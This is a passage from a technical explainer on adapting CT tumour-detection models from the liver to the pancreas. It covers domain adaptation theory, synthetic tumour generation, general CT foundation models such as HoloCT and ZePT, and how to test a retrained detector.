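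A single rule could probably detect tumours in both the liver and the pancreas, but the images differ, and the theorems rule out a guarantee here too. Suppose round dark spots in the pancreas are tumours in one world and harmless in another. The liver labels and unlabelled pancreas scans are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm produces the same detector in both, and that detector must do badly in at least one.

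Radiologists know what pancreatic tumours look like, but a training method needs a source for that knowledge. The source can be labelled pancreatic tumours or an assumption that the engineer builds in, such as that small pancreatic tumours look like small liver tumours.

Unlabelled scans still have some value. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which having many unlabelled target examples reduces the number of labelled source examples needed. But they show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

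### Matching features and adapting at test time

One popular approach is meant to reduce the difference term directly. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify patches as liver or pancreas from the encoder's features. The encoder is trained to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart but that can still be used to detect liver tumours. If this succeeds, the features of the two organs have the same distribution.

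The process can match the wrong things. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with numbers on a line. Source points lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target points lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The simple rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every point in both sets correctly.

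If we add 1 to every source point and subtract 1 from every target point, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the positive source points now lie in the upper half and the positive target points in the lower half, so any rule that classifies a point correctly in one set misclassifies the same point in the other. Matching the sets reduces d to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. In a CT scan, the equivalent mistake would be to match liver tumours with loops of bowel beside the pancreas because both are dark and round.

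Matching the feature distributions of the two organs also causes errors when tumours are more common in one set than in the other, because the detector then marks the same share of patches in both. Suppose tumours appear in half the liver training patches and 1 per cent of the pancreas patches. A detector that is perfect on the liver then marks half the pancreas patches, and at least 49 of every 50 marks are false alarms. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower limit on the error in such cases, which rises with the difference in label frequencies.

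This effect can appear partway through training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that when Zhao and colleagues adapted networks between sets of handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the target digits rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. A hospital without labelled pancreatic tumours could not measure such a fall, so it would not know when to stop training.

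Test-time adaptation changes a detector after installation, using the unlabelled scans it receives. The best-known version, Tent, adjusts the few weights that rescale features inside the network so that the output becomes more confident. For a voxel with tumour probability p, it lowers the entropy:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If a new scanner has lowered the probability of a real liver tumour from 0.95 to 0.70, reducing the entropy pushes the probability back up. But if the liver network gives a pancreatic tumour a probability of 0.30, the entropy is 0.61, and the direct way to reduce it is to lower the probability further. At 0.01 the entropy is 0.06. Adaptation would make the network more confident in its mistake, because the loss contains nothing that favours the right answer. An experiment could turn out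 differently, since the adjusted weights affect all voxels at once.

*ReSeg* (Yu and Zheng, 2026) includes ZeroShotSAM, a method that fine-tunes itself at test time, in a comparison on outlining the liver, spleen and kidneys. Its average Dice score was 0.85 and 0.78 on two CT collections but 0.17 on positron emission tomography (PET), which maps the uptake of a radioactive tracer. The method also received a point inside the target on each slice. A user can easily supply that point for an organ, but someone must already have found a tumour to place a point inside it.

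### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a network on artificial scans instead of real ones, with brightness, texture and sharpness varied far more than they vary in practice. This prepares the network for unfamiliar images, because a real scan from a new machine then resembles one more variation.

ReSeg, the method that Yu and Zheng developed, applies this idea to the abdomen. It starts from segmentation masks of 104 structures in 1,204 patients and uses none of the CT images themselves. For each artificial image, the program gives every structure l its own random average brightness μ and spread σ, then draws each voxel from a normal distribution:

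brightness of a voxel in structure l ~ N(μₗ, σₗ²)

The liver may be darker than the spleen in one image and brighter in the next. The program then adds noise and blur and lowers the resolution by random amounts. It also varies the range from which it draws the averages, so that some images have strong contrast and others very little. Varying the range raised the average Dice score from 0.856 to 0.885 in a test on four collections.

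Training has two stages. In the first, the program scatters shapes from different patients at random and makes two images of each arrangement with different brightness values. A network learns to give the same structure similar features in both images. In the second stage, the shapes keep their true positions within one patient, and another network learns to outline the liver, the spleen and both kidneys.

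The table shows average Dice scores for those organs. For comparison, Yu and Zheng trained nnU-Net on real scans, either from the same collection as the test scans or from the other image type.

| Test scans | nnU-Net, same collection | nnU-Net, other image type | ReSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV, CT | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| AMOS, CT | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Learn2Reg, MRI | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AMOS, MRI | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

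ReSeg, which was trained without any real images, scored 5 to 8 points below a network trained on the type of scan being tested. On PET it scored 0.72, lower than on CT or MRI but far above ZeroShotSAM. This is strong evidence that randomised training can prepare a network for new image types.

ReSeg still needs retraining for a new target. Its training labels merge the pancreas with the background, so the finished network treats the pancreas as background, much as a LiTS detector does. To outline parts of the heart, Yu and Zheng made new artificial images from 13 heart masks and retrained the second network, which then scored 0.88 on CT and 0.84 on MRI. "Retraining-free" in the paper's title therefore refers to new kinds of scans of the same organs.

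The same method would be harder to apply to tumours. An organ keeps its typical shape and position when its brightness changes, whereas a small tumour is recognisable mainly because it is brighter or darker than the tissue around it. ReSeg also works with voxels 3 mm wide, so a tumour 2 cm across spans fewer than seven of them. This resolution is enough to outline a liver but shows little detail in a small cancer.

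### How DiffTumor paints a tumour

Artificial tumours provide pancreas scans with tumour labels, which the other methods lack. Chen and colleagues train the three parts of their system, DiffTumor, one after another.

The first is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a CT patch and then rebuilds it. The encoder turns a patch of 96 voxels a side into a grid of 24 positions a side. At each position it keeps the closest match from a learned list of 16,384 patterns, each described by eight numbers. The decoder rebuilds the patch from these patterns. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt patches. Two further networks learn to spot rebuilt images, which pushes the decoder towards realistic texture. Chen and colleagues used 9,262 unlabelled scans for this stage, which took a week on four high-end graphics processors.

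The second part is a diffusion model, which learns to create an image by removing noise. It works on the compressed patches, because full CT patches would need much more computation. During training, the program takes the compressed form z₀ of a patch with a real tumour and adds random noise ε in steps:

z_t = √(1 − β_t) z_{t−1} + √β_t ε

The constant β_t sets how much noise step t adds. After the last step, almost nothing of the original remains. The program also prepares two clues. One is the tumour mask m, which is 1 inside the tumour and 0 elsewhere. The other is the healthy surroundings, which it obtains by blanking out the tumour:

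z_healthy = (1 − m) ⊙ z₀

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. A network ε_θ then tries to predict the noise from the noisy patch, the two clues and the step number. Training lowers the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, z_healthy, m, t)‖²

To paint a new tumour, the program takes a healthy scan, chooses a mask and starts from pure noise. The network removes the noise step by step, and the decoder turns the result back into a CT image. Because the network also receives the surrounding healthy tissue as an input, it only has to fill the masked area with something that fits, without learning what a pancreas looks like. Four steps were enough for good results, at about 0.2 seconds per tumour, whereas a single step failed to produce realistic tissue.

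The third part is the detector, an ordinary U-Net, nnU-Net or Swin UNETR that continues its training on scans with painted tumours. The program makes these scans by placing tumour-shaped masks in healthy pancreases and painting a tumour into each mask. It then uses the masks as labels. Chen and colleagues used 120 scans with a healthy pancreas for this stage.

In a test with different numbers of annotated tumours, a single one seemed to be enough to train the generator, a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of small tumours.

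### Tumours modelled by hand

An older method creates tumours without learning from any. Hu and colleagues wrote down what radiologists know about liver tumours as a sequence of image-processing steps:

1. Choose a random place in the liver and reject it if a blood vessel lies within the planned tumour. The program finds vessels by looking for voxels at least 15 HU brighter than the average liver.
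2. Create a texture from random noise. Its average brightness lies between 30 HU and 10 HU below the liver's own average, and it is then smoothed until the grain resembles real tissue.
3. Create a shape by stretching a sphere unevenly, bending its surface at random and blurring its edge.
4. Blend the texture into the scan.

The last step uses the blurred mask t, which runs from 0 outside the tumour to 1 inside:

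new HU = (1 − t) × old HU + t × tumour HU

At an edge voxel where the blending weight t is 0.5, liver at 100 HU and tumour texture at 60 HU blend to 80 HU. The program can also push neighbouring tissue outwards and brighten the rim, as happens around some larger tumours.

A U-Net trained only on these artificial liver tumours, painted into 116 healthy livers, reached a Dice score of 0.598 on real ones. The same network trained on 101 scans with real labelled tumours reached 0.575. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two performed about equally.

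The details of the recipe mattered most for small tumours. The full recipe found 61.8 per cent of tumours with a radius under 5 mm. This fell to 33.4 per cent without very small examples in the training set, and to 26.4 per cent without the bent surface and blurred edge, perhaps because the network learned to look for unnaturally sharp borders.

### What happened in the pancreas

Chen and colleagues trained their liver networks further on pancreas scans with one of the two kinds of artificial tumour added. The table shows the percentage of real pancreatic tumours under 2 cm that each network found.

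| Network | Hand-modelled tumours | Generated from liver tumours | Real pancreatic tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 56.3 | 56.3 | 64.3 |
| nnU-Net | 56.3 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| Swin UNETR | 63.4 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

If the test contained 112 tumours, as the percentages suggest, the U-Net found 63 after training on generated tumours and 72 after training on real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Swin UNETR, the difference was one tumour.

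Tumour appearance seems to carry over from the kidney as well as from the liver, since a generator trained on kidney tumours gave 61.6 per cent for the U-Net. But the hand-modelled tumours matched the liver-trained generator on the U-Net and came within 7 points of it on the other two networks. Precise appearance therefore seems to matter less than having roughly tumour-like spots in the right organ with the right label.

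Realistic-looking generated tumours are also not necessarily more useful for training. Four radiologists each examined 120 real and 120 generated pancreatic tumours, and mistook between 56 and 78 per cent of the generated ones for real. Yet the U-Net performed no better when trained on these tumours than on those from the cruder method.

None of this makes the original liver detector work on the pancreas. In every case the network had to train again on pancreas scans with tumour masks. The artificial tumours replaced the radiologists' labels, which are the expensive part, but the hospital still has to retrain, test and install a new detector. In terms of the theory, the scans with artificial tumours build in an assumption that unlabelled scans can't provide, namely that tumour-like spots in the pancreas count as tumours.

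### Limits of artificial tumours

The experiment still relied indirectly on labelled pancreatic tumours. Chen and colleagues chose their healthy scans with the Universal Model, which had learned from such labels, and kept those in which it found a pancreas but no tumour. The model also misses some tumours, and a missed cancer in a "healthy" scan would teach the detector to ignore similar ones. A hospital could instead use radiology reports to select healthy scans and check that the patients did not develop pancreatic cancer in the following years.

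The sensitivities are also reported without false-alarm rates. A network that marks many dark spots in the pancreas can find more than half the tumours and still be useless in practice. This is a particular concern with hand-modelled tumours, because a network trained on them might learn to mark any dark blob, including harmless cysts.

Larger tumours are harder to imitate because the similarity between organs applies to tumours under 2 cm, and bigger ones push neighbouring tissue aside or grow into it. DiffTumor changes only the tissue inside the mask, so the surrounding tissue stays the same. Chen and colleagues show a generated pancreatic tumour right beside blood vessels that had neither moved nor narrowed. Other failures were sickle-shaped, or as dark as fat or fluid.

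A test on tumours of all sizes suggests that appearance matters more when the targets are not limited to small tumours. The U-Net had a Dice score of 0.560 when trained on real pancreatic tumours alone, 0.559 when hand-modelled tumours were added and 0.648 when generated ones were added instead. For this test the generator had learned from pancreatic tumours, so the result does not show that learning from liver tumours would help as much.

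The most serious shortcoming of painted tumours is that they lack the indirect signs of cancer. Painting a tumour into a healthy gland leaves the pancreatic duct unchanged, whereas a real cancer often widens it. The network is therefore trained on hundreds of tumours with normal ducts and cannot learn from them to connect a wide duct with cancer. It may also mark a widened duct as a tumour, because the duct is dark and the healthy training scans contain few widened ducts. Training on painted tumours should therefore help least with cancers that match the gland in brightness.

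An engineer could in principle paint the duct changes too, by widening the duct between the tumour and the tail of the pancreas. The program would need a reliable outline of the duct and a rule for how much to widen it. That rule would have to come from real patients, so some labelling would still be needed.

### Adding a few real tumours

Artificial tumours have so far been most useful when added to real ones. When Chen and colleagues added them to a training set of real pancreatic tumours, sensitivity for small tumours rose by 7 to 9 percentage points, to 71.4 per cent for the U-Net, 75.0 for nnU-Net and 79.5 for Swin UNETR. Across five splits of the data, the U-Net's average Dice score for tumours of all sizes rose from 0.512 to 0.600.

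The networks trained with artificial tumours also had 120 more training scans, which could explain some of the gain. But using hand-modelled tumours also added scans, and the Dice score did not rise. The benefit also held on 532 scans from another hospital, Johns Hopkins, containing 690 ductal adenocarcinomas. Adding generated tumours raised the U-Net's sensitivity there by an average of 16.4 percentage points.

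These networks were trained on 96 scans with real tumours. The results don't show how well a detector would work with only ten or twenty real cases, which is all that many hospitals have.

With so few cases, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted average of the two errors:

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

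The difference between this average and the true target error is at most

(1 − α)(½ d + λ)

In the example with rules A and B, ½d + λ was at least 0.7. Equal weights then allow a difference of 0.35 or more, while α = 0.9 can reduce it to 0.07. But a high α makes training depend on a handful of patients, whose peculiarities the network may learn. The best α depends on how many cases there are and how much the two sets differ. In experiments on text sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than using either set alone or weighting every example equally.

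Painted pancreas scans can replace the source in this formula. They should resemble real pancreatic cases more closely than liver scans do, so the difference term is smaller and the engineer can safely give them more weight. The engineer can reasonably train on liver and painted pancreas scans first, then continue with a mixture that oversamples the real pancreatic tumours.

*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* notes that a few labelled target examples may be more useful for training than for tuning a method that otherwise uses no target labels. A hospital should still keep some real tumours out of training for testing. Synthetic tumours reflect the generator's errors, so a detector can score well on them and still miss real cancers of kinds the generator does not reproduce.

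## Using a general CT model instead

All the methods so far require the hospital to retrain its detector on scans with real or artificial pancreatic tumours. A general CT model might spare the hospital that work, because the developers have already trained the model on many organs and lesions.

People make two claims about general CT models. The first is that a single model can cover many organs because it has been trained on all of them. The second is that a model can find tumours in an organ even if its training data included no labelled tumours from that organ. A hospital that wants to add the pancreas needs only the first claim to be true, since labelled pancreatic tumours exist and developers have trained models on them. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, while the evidence for the second is much weaker.

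### ZePT and tumours absent from training

An ordinary network has a fixed list of outputs and cannot mark a tumour type that is not on it. *ZePT* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses learned queries instead. A query is a list of numbers that the program compares with the image features at each place in the scan. The closer the match, the more likely that place belongs to the query's target.

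Jiang and colleagues first trained 25 queries to respond to 25 classes of organ, including the pancreas. They then added the LiTS and KiTS datasets and trained another 20 queries to mark tumours. Only liver and kidney tumours had labels.

The organ queries help the tumour queries by showing where tissue looks abnormal. At each place, the program takes the strongest response r from any organ query and reverses its sign:

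anomaly = −max(r₁, …, r₂₅)

It then rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the places above 0.5. Suppose the strongest responses in a scan range from 0.1 to 0.9. Healthy pancreas with a response of 0.8 gets a rescaled anomaly score of 0.125, while a tumour with a response of 0.3 gets 0.75. The tumour queries use only the places that were kept, which excludes the healthy pancreas. Tissue outside the 25 classes may also score above 0.5, and the tumour queries must then distinguish it from a tumour.

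The program labels what a query has found by matching the query to a written description of a class. GPT-4 drafted these descriptions, which cover features such as location, shape and size, and doctors corrected them. The program can therefore label pancreatic tumours from a description, without any labelled scans.

On the Decathlon's pancreatic masses, ZePT had a Dice score of 0.377. Eight earlier methods trained on the same data scored between 0.097 and 0.194. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the tumour, ZePT's false positive rate was 35 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best of the others. This was a large advance in 2023, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ZePT trailed models trained on the target tumours. On the Decathlon's withheld scans, nnU-Net had already reached 0.528.

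ZePT may also help explain why the liver detectors failed in the cross-organ test. Its tumour labels came only from the liver and kidney, yet it could partly outline pancreatic tumours. Unlike the liver detectors, it had trained on scans in which the pancreas was labelled as an organ. This is consistent with labels and context causing most of the failure, although ZePT differs from an ordinary detector in many other ways.

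ZePT's scores for other tumours were 0.272 in the lung, 0.305 in the colon and 0.529 for what are labelled hepatic vessel tumours in the paper. The last group consists of liver tumours, which ZePT had already been trained on in LiTS, so its average over four "unseen" types is too favourable. The method is also likely to perform poorly on pancreatic cancers that are as bright as the surrounding gland, because the pancreas query may respond to them as it does to normal tissue.

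### How HoloCT turns words into a mask

Newer general models let the user name a target in ordinary words. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes HoloCT, which outlines structures, answers questions about a scan and drafts reports. Its developers trained and tested it on 195,921 CT scans from 73 public datasets and five hospitals, with masks covering 246 anatomical structures and 50 types of lesion.

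HoloCT processes each scan in two ways. One encoder takes in the whole scan at reduced resolution, and the other uses voxels 1.5 mm wide to preserve detail. A language model receives the results of both, along with the user's request. For each target in the request, such as "pancreatic tumour", it produces a list of 48 numbers, q. A decoder calculates 48 features, F(u), for every voxel u. The program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

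p(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q·F(u)))

For example, suppose the lists have two numbers instead of 48, and q is (2, −1). A voxel with features (1.5, 0.5) scores 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. A voxel with features (0.2, 1.0) scores −0.6, which gives 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the first voxel belongs to the mask.

A new phrase produces a new q, so the user can ask for a target that had no label in training. The result may be good if the model has learned each part of the phrase. For example, a model that has learned "thyroid" and "tumour" separately might produce a useful q for "thyroid tumour". The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested.

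### Known and unseen targets

Xie and colleagues kept 12 public datasets out of training and used them to test the larger version of the model, HoloCT-8B. On 37 categories with labels seen in training, its mean Dice score was 0.658, compared with 0.319 for specialist nnU-Nets and 0.550 for VoxTell, another model that accepts free text. On 14 categories with unseen labels, HoloCT-8B scored 0.414 and VoxTell 0.340.

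The result for known categories is mainly about normal anatomy, since 33 of the 37 categories are organs, vessels, bones and other normal structures. The specialist models also did surprisingly badly. On a collection of children's scans, they outlined the liver with a Dice score of 0.71, while two general models, VISTA3D and VoxTell, reached 0.95 and 0.96. PanSegNet, the pancreas network in the earlier comparison of hospitals, lost only 5 to 10 points on unfamiliar collections, so a carefully built specialist model would probably have narrowed the gap.

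A fairer test of coverage uses held-out scans from the same datasets as the training scans. On these, one HoloCT model averaged 0.816 over 272 categories, against 0.799 for 82 separate nnU-Nets. A single model can therefore replace many specialist models without losing average accuracy, at least on scans like those it was trained on.

In this study, "unseen" means that the exact label was absent from training, but the training data included closely related labels for many of the unseen targets. One of the 14 unseen targets is "pancreatic parenchyma", the tissue of the pancreas. Another is pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, yet the collection includes thousands of masks labelled "pancreas tumour" or "pancreas lesion". About 2,000 of these come from PASTA-Gen, a set of synthetic scans.

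The table shows Dice scores without fine-tuning. The last two rows come from hospital scans and are not among the 14 categories.

| Target | Closest labels in HoloCT's training | HoloCT-8B | VoxTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic parenchyma | Pancreas | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma | Pancreatic tumours and lesions | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | Liver tumours | 0.64 | 0.31 |
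| Adrenocortical carcinoma | Adrenal glands, two adrenal tumours | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Bone lesion | Bones, synthetic bone metastases | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Thyroid tumour | Thyroid gland | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Laryngeal cancer | Larynx | 0.49 | 0.11 |

The two pancreas rows are not a fair comparison because they come from PANORAMA, a collection VoxTell had trained on. Four of the 14 unseen categories come from PANORAMA. Without them, HoloCT's average falls to 0.35 and VoxTell's to 0.17. This widens HoloCT's lead, but it also means the average over all 14 categories overstates how well HoloCT does on unfamiliar targets.

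### Screening for nine types of lesion

The segmentation tests used only scans that contained the target, so they could not measure false alarms in healthy patients. Xie and colleagues therefore ran screening tests too, in which the model had to decide whether a lesion was present. They summarised the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of patients correctly flagged, FP the false alarms and FN the missed patients. In the PANORAMA test, HoloCT's percentages correspond to 55 cancers found, 10 missed and 24 false alarms among 154 patients without cancer. The F1 score is 110 / (110 + 24 + 10), or 0.76. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all lesion types.

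The table gives F1 scores for nine types of lesion in outside datasets. The specialists are nnU-Nets trained on scans from those datasets.

| Lesion | Label known? | HoloCT-8B, unchanged | HoloCT-8B, fine-tuned | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic lesion | Yes | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Liver lesion | Yes | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bleeding inside the skull, any type | Yes | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
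| Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma | No | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Epidural bleeding | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Subdural bleeding | No | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | No | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Bleeding within brain tissue | No | 0 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Bleeding into the brain's ventricles | No | 0 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.397 | 0.859 | 0.767 |

The tests before and after fine-tuning cover the same lesion types and almost the same patients. In PANORAMA, for example, the percentages are consistent with 65 cancer patients in one test and 66 in the other. The rise from 0.397 to 0.859 therefore comes from fine-tuning rather than an easier test.

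The rise came mostly from types of bleeding that HoloCT had learned under one general label, and from a set of pancreatic lesions called QUBIQ. Very little came from pancreatic cancer, which HoloCT already detected fairly well. In QUBIQ, HoloCT found only two of ten lesions before fine-tuning and nine afterwards. Its earlier training had included the label "pancreas lesion", so training on a label did not ensure good results on scans from a new source.

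The specialists' score for pancreatic cancer is suspiciously low. Their percentages imply that nnU-Net found 44 of the 66 cancers and flagged all 154 patients without cancer. Xie and colleagues counted a patient as flagged if nnU-Net marked any tumour, however small. An engineer building a real detector would set a minimum size or a higher threshold. Without the pancreatic cancer row, HoloCT's lead over the specialists falls from 0.092 to 0.049.

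HoloCT's pancreas results also vary between scan collections. It was trained partly on PanTS, a large pancreas dataset. On held-out PanTS scans, it correctly flagged 73 of the 151 patients with lesions and wrongly flagged 18 of the 750 without. It missed about half the patients with lesions, compared with 15 per cent in PANORAMA. Some of the difference may arise because PanTS's lesion label is broader than PANORAMA's, which covers a single type of cancer.

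Nearly a third of the PANORAMA patients had cancer. If only 1 per cent had cancer, HoloCT's F1 score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.10, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The wording of the request can change the results as much as an alarm threshold does. When Xie and colleagues asked HoloCT only whether pancreatic cancer was present, it found 32 of the 65 cancers, with 8 false alarms. When they also asked for a mask, it found 55, with 24 false alarms. In tests without a mask request on another collection, AbdomenAtlas, HoloCT found 63 per cent of patients with pancreatic lesions when asked about those lesions alone, but 23 per cent when asked about several organs together. A hospital should therefore choose the wording before it tests the model and use the same wording afterwards.

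### Tumours in an organ with no tumour labels

HoloCT's thyroid results are a better test of how it handles unfamiliar tumours than its pancreas results, because its public training data included labels for the thyroid gland but none for thyroid tumours. In 141 patients from a Chinese hospital, 109 of whom had a tumour, the unchanged model flagged 38 per cent of those with tumours and 41 per cent of those without, so it was no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

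The F1 score of 0.503 does not make this obvious. Because most of the patients had tumours, a program that flagged everyone would score 0.872. After fine-tuning on scans from the same hospital, HoloCT scored only slightly higher, at 0.879, but it now flagged 86 per cent of patients with tumours and 34 per cent of those without, a real improvement that the F1 score alone does not show.

The same unchanged model outlined thyroid tumours with a Dice score of 0.62 when every scan in the test contained one. It can evidently combine what it learned about the thyroid with what it learned about tumours elsewhere, and mark roughly the right area. This helps a doctor measure a tumour they have already found, but it does not help them find one.

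Similarly, HoloCT outlined bleeding into the brain's ventricles with a Dice score of 0.35 when told to mark it, but found none of the cases when asked whether it was present. Even if a model can "segment unseen tumours", a test with no healthy patients therefore cannot show that it would work as a detector.

### VISTA3D, VoxTell and HoloCT on the pancreas

VISTA3D, published in 2025, outlines structures that the user selects by name from a long but fixed list. VoxTell, from 2026, accepts free text. Xie and colleagues compared both with HoloCT on pancreatic tumours from several sources. The nnU-Nets in the table were trained on the public collections used for HoloCT, with a separate model for most datasets. A dash means the model does not support the target.

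| Test scans | VISTA3D | VoxTell | HoloCT-8B | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decathlon | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Radboud University Medical Center | – | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| QUBIQ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

VISTA3D lists pancreatic tumours as a target but outlined them poorly, so a hospital can't assume that the model handles every listed target well. VoxTell did best on the Decathlon, where its score exceeds the 0.63 agreement between two clinicians. This suggests that it had learned that collection's labelling conventions or had trained on some of the test scans. Xie and colleagues report checking VISTA3D's training data for overlap with the test scans, but don't report doing so for VoxTell.

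Most of the models did poorly on the QUBIQ scans, and something about the scans seems to be the cause. VoxTell scored only 0.04 on them for the pancreas itself, an organ it outlines well on other scans. Differences in how the files store or crop the images could cause such a failure, and a hospital should rule them out before concluding that the model is at fault.

None of these models solves the problem of indirect signs. HoloCT outlined the pancreatic duct in PANORAMA with a Dice score of only 0.26, although its collection includes 8,801 duct masks. The low score is partly expected, because the duct is so thin that an error of one voxel matters. Still, it gives little reason to expect that HoloCT can use a widened duct to find a cancer that matches the gland in brightness, so a hospital should test the model on those cancers separately.

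### Clicks, example scans and report sentences

Some general models have the user click on the target or draw a box around it instead of naming it. Many are adaptations of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was built for ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues tested three of them on 388 private scans of colon tumours. The one given a single click had a Dice score of 0.28, and the two given a loose box scored 0.26 and 0.29. ZePT scored 0.36 with no help from a user.

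Like ZeroShotSAM, these models need someone to find the tumour first, so they cannot replace a detector. They could still draft tumour outlines for radiologists to correct when labelling scans for retraining.

Other models learn the task from a few example images with masks, which the user supplies along with the new scan. Their weights don't change, so they need no retraining. *Concept-to-Pixel* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models on eight sets of two-dimensional images, none of them showing the pancreas. The early model UniverSeg averaged 0.68, against 0.87 for nnU-Nets trained on each set. On CT images of COVID-19, it scored 0.39, against 0.79 for nnU-Net. The newer SR-ICL matched the nnU-Net average and scored 0.83 on the COVID-19 images.

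These models depend heavily on how closely the examples match the new case. Pancreatic tumours vary in position, brightness and contrast phase, so a few examples may not be enough. The hospital would still need some labelled pancreatic tumours, though far fewer than for retraining.

Models can be trained on radiology reports instead of masks. For *TotalFM*, Yamamoto and Kikuchi (2026) cut individual organs out of CT scans and trained a model to match them with sentences from the reports. To check an organ for a lesion, the model compares the organ's image with a sentence describing the lesion and one describing a normal organ, and picks the closer match. TotalFM had a higher F1 score than Merlin, an earlier general CT model, in 9 of 14 organs.

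This approach has two drawbacks for tumour detection. The result applies to the whole organ, so a radiologist still has to find the lesion. The training also treated an organ as normal if the report did not mention it, and added about 107,000 sentences describing such organs that way. If the radiologist had overlooked a small pancreatic tumour, the model would learn to call that pancreas normal.

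### General-purpose assistants

General-purpose assistants can also answer questions about images. Xie and colleagues tested one, Qwen3-VL-32B, on DeepTumorVQA, the benchmark of questions about tumours on CT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HuluMed-32B is a model for medical images and text.

| Type of question | Qwen3-VL-32B | HuluMed-32B | HoloCT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 46 | 55 | 81 |
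| Measurement | 20 | 30 | 59 |
| Visual reasoning | 32 | 41 | 59 |
| Medical reasoning | 27 | 33 | 68 |

The questions are either yes-or-no or multiple choice with up to four options. Random guessing would be right half the time on the yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on those with four options, so Qwen3-VL did little better than guessing on most of the benchmark. The comparison favours HoloCT, which was trained on other questions from the same benchmark.

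HoloCT-8B is itself built on a smaller member of the Qwen3-VL family, so its advantage must come from its CT encoders and training on CT scans rather than from a stronger language model. This suggests that a general-purpose assistant needs a good way to take in three-dimensional scans as well as medical knowledge.

Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, and its scores are a poor guide to how the much stronger GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4 families would perform. A hospital that wants to try one of these models should test it on the same scans as the other candidates, including healthy scans, and record how the hospital converted each scan into images. It should also ask the model for a slice number or a mask for every suspected tumour, because a written answer such as "mass in the pancreatic head" is hard to check across hundreds of slices.

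### Fine-tuning a general model on local scans

A general model can fail at a new hospital even on an organ and a type of lesion it was trained on. HoloCT's training included colon tumours, but in 166 patients from another Chinese hospital the unchanged model flagged 44 per cent of those with colon lesions and 61 per cent of those without. A hospital that installed it because of its average scores would have had a detector that performed worse than chance.

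After fine-tuning on about 670 colon scans from that hospital, together with the thyroid scans, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. Some of the change may have come from the later test no longer asking for a mask. The fine-tuned HoloCT classified 147 of the 166 patients correctly, compared with 138 for the best of four radiologists. A small specialist classifier trained on the hospital's colon scans did no better than chance.

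For the colon scans, Xie and colleagues used no tumour outlines, only a yes-or-no label for each patient based on tissue examined under a microscope. A hospital can often get such labels from its pathology records, whereas outlining tumours on 670 scans at 40 minutes each would take a radiologist about 450 hours. If the same approach works for the pancreas, it would remove much of the work of retraining. It may not work there, because pancreatic tumours are often smaller than colon lesions and a yes-or-no label does not give the tumour's location.

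A general model may offer less of an advantage where outlines are available. After fine-tuning on the same hospital scans, HoloCT and nnU-Net both outlined thyroid tumours with a Dice score of 0.82. Across five types of tumour from three hospitals, HoloCT averaged 0.696 and the specialist models averaged 0.681.

A sensible first step is to run one or two general models unchanged on local pancreas scans, with and without tumours, before paying for new labels. If a model finds enough small cancers at an acceptable rate of false alarms, the hospital may not need to retrain anything, although a product that covers many conditions can complicate approval. If neither model is good enough, the hospital can fine-tune one of them and retrain its own liver network on the same pancreas scans, then keep whichever does better on patients whose scans were not used to train either.

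## Testing the retrained detector before it is used on patients

Before a hospital relies on its new detector, whether a retrained liver network or a general model, it needs to know what share of pancreatic cancers the detector finds and how many cancer-free patients it wrongly flags. Results on the validation scans from training are too favourable because the engineer has already used those scans to choose weights and thresholds. The final test needs new patients and a detector whose weights, alarm threshold and clean-up rules stay fixed until the test is over.

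### Choosing the test scans

The test must exclude patients whose scans were used in training, and public scans that may have been used in pretraining. It is safer to use scans from the hospital's own archive and from at least one hospital that supplied no training data.

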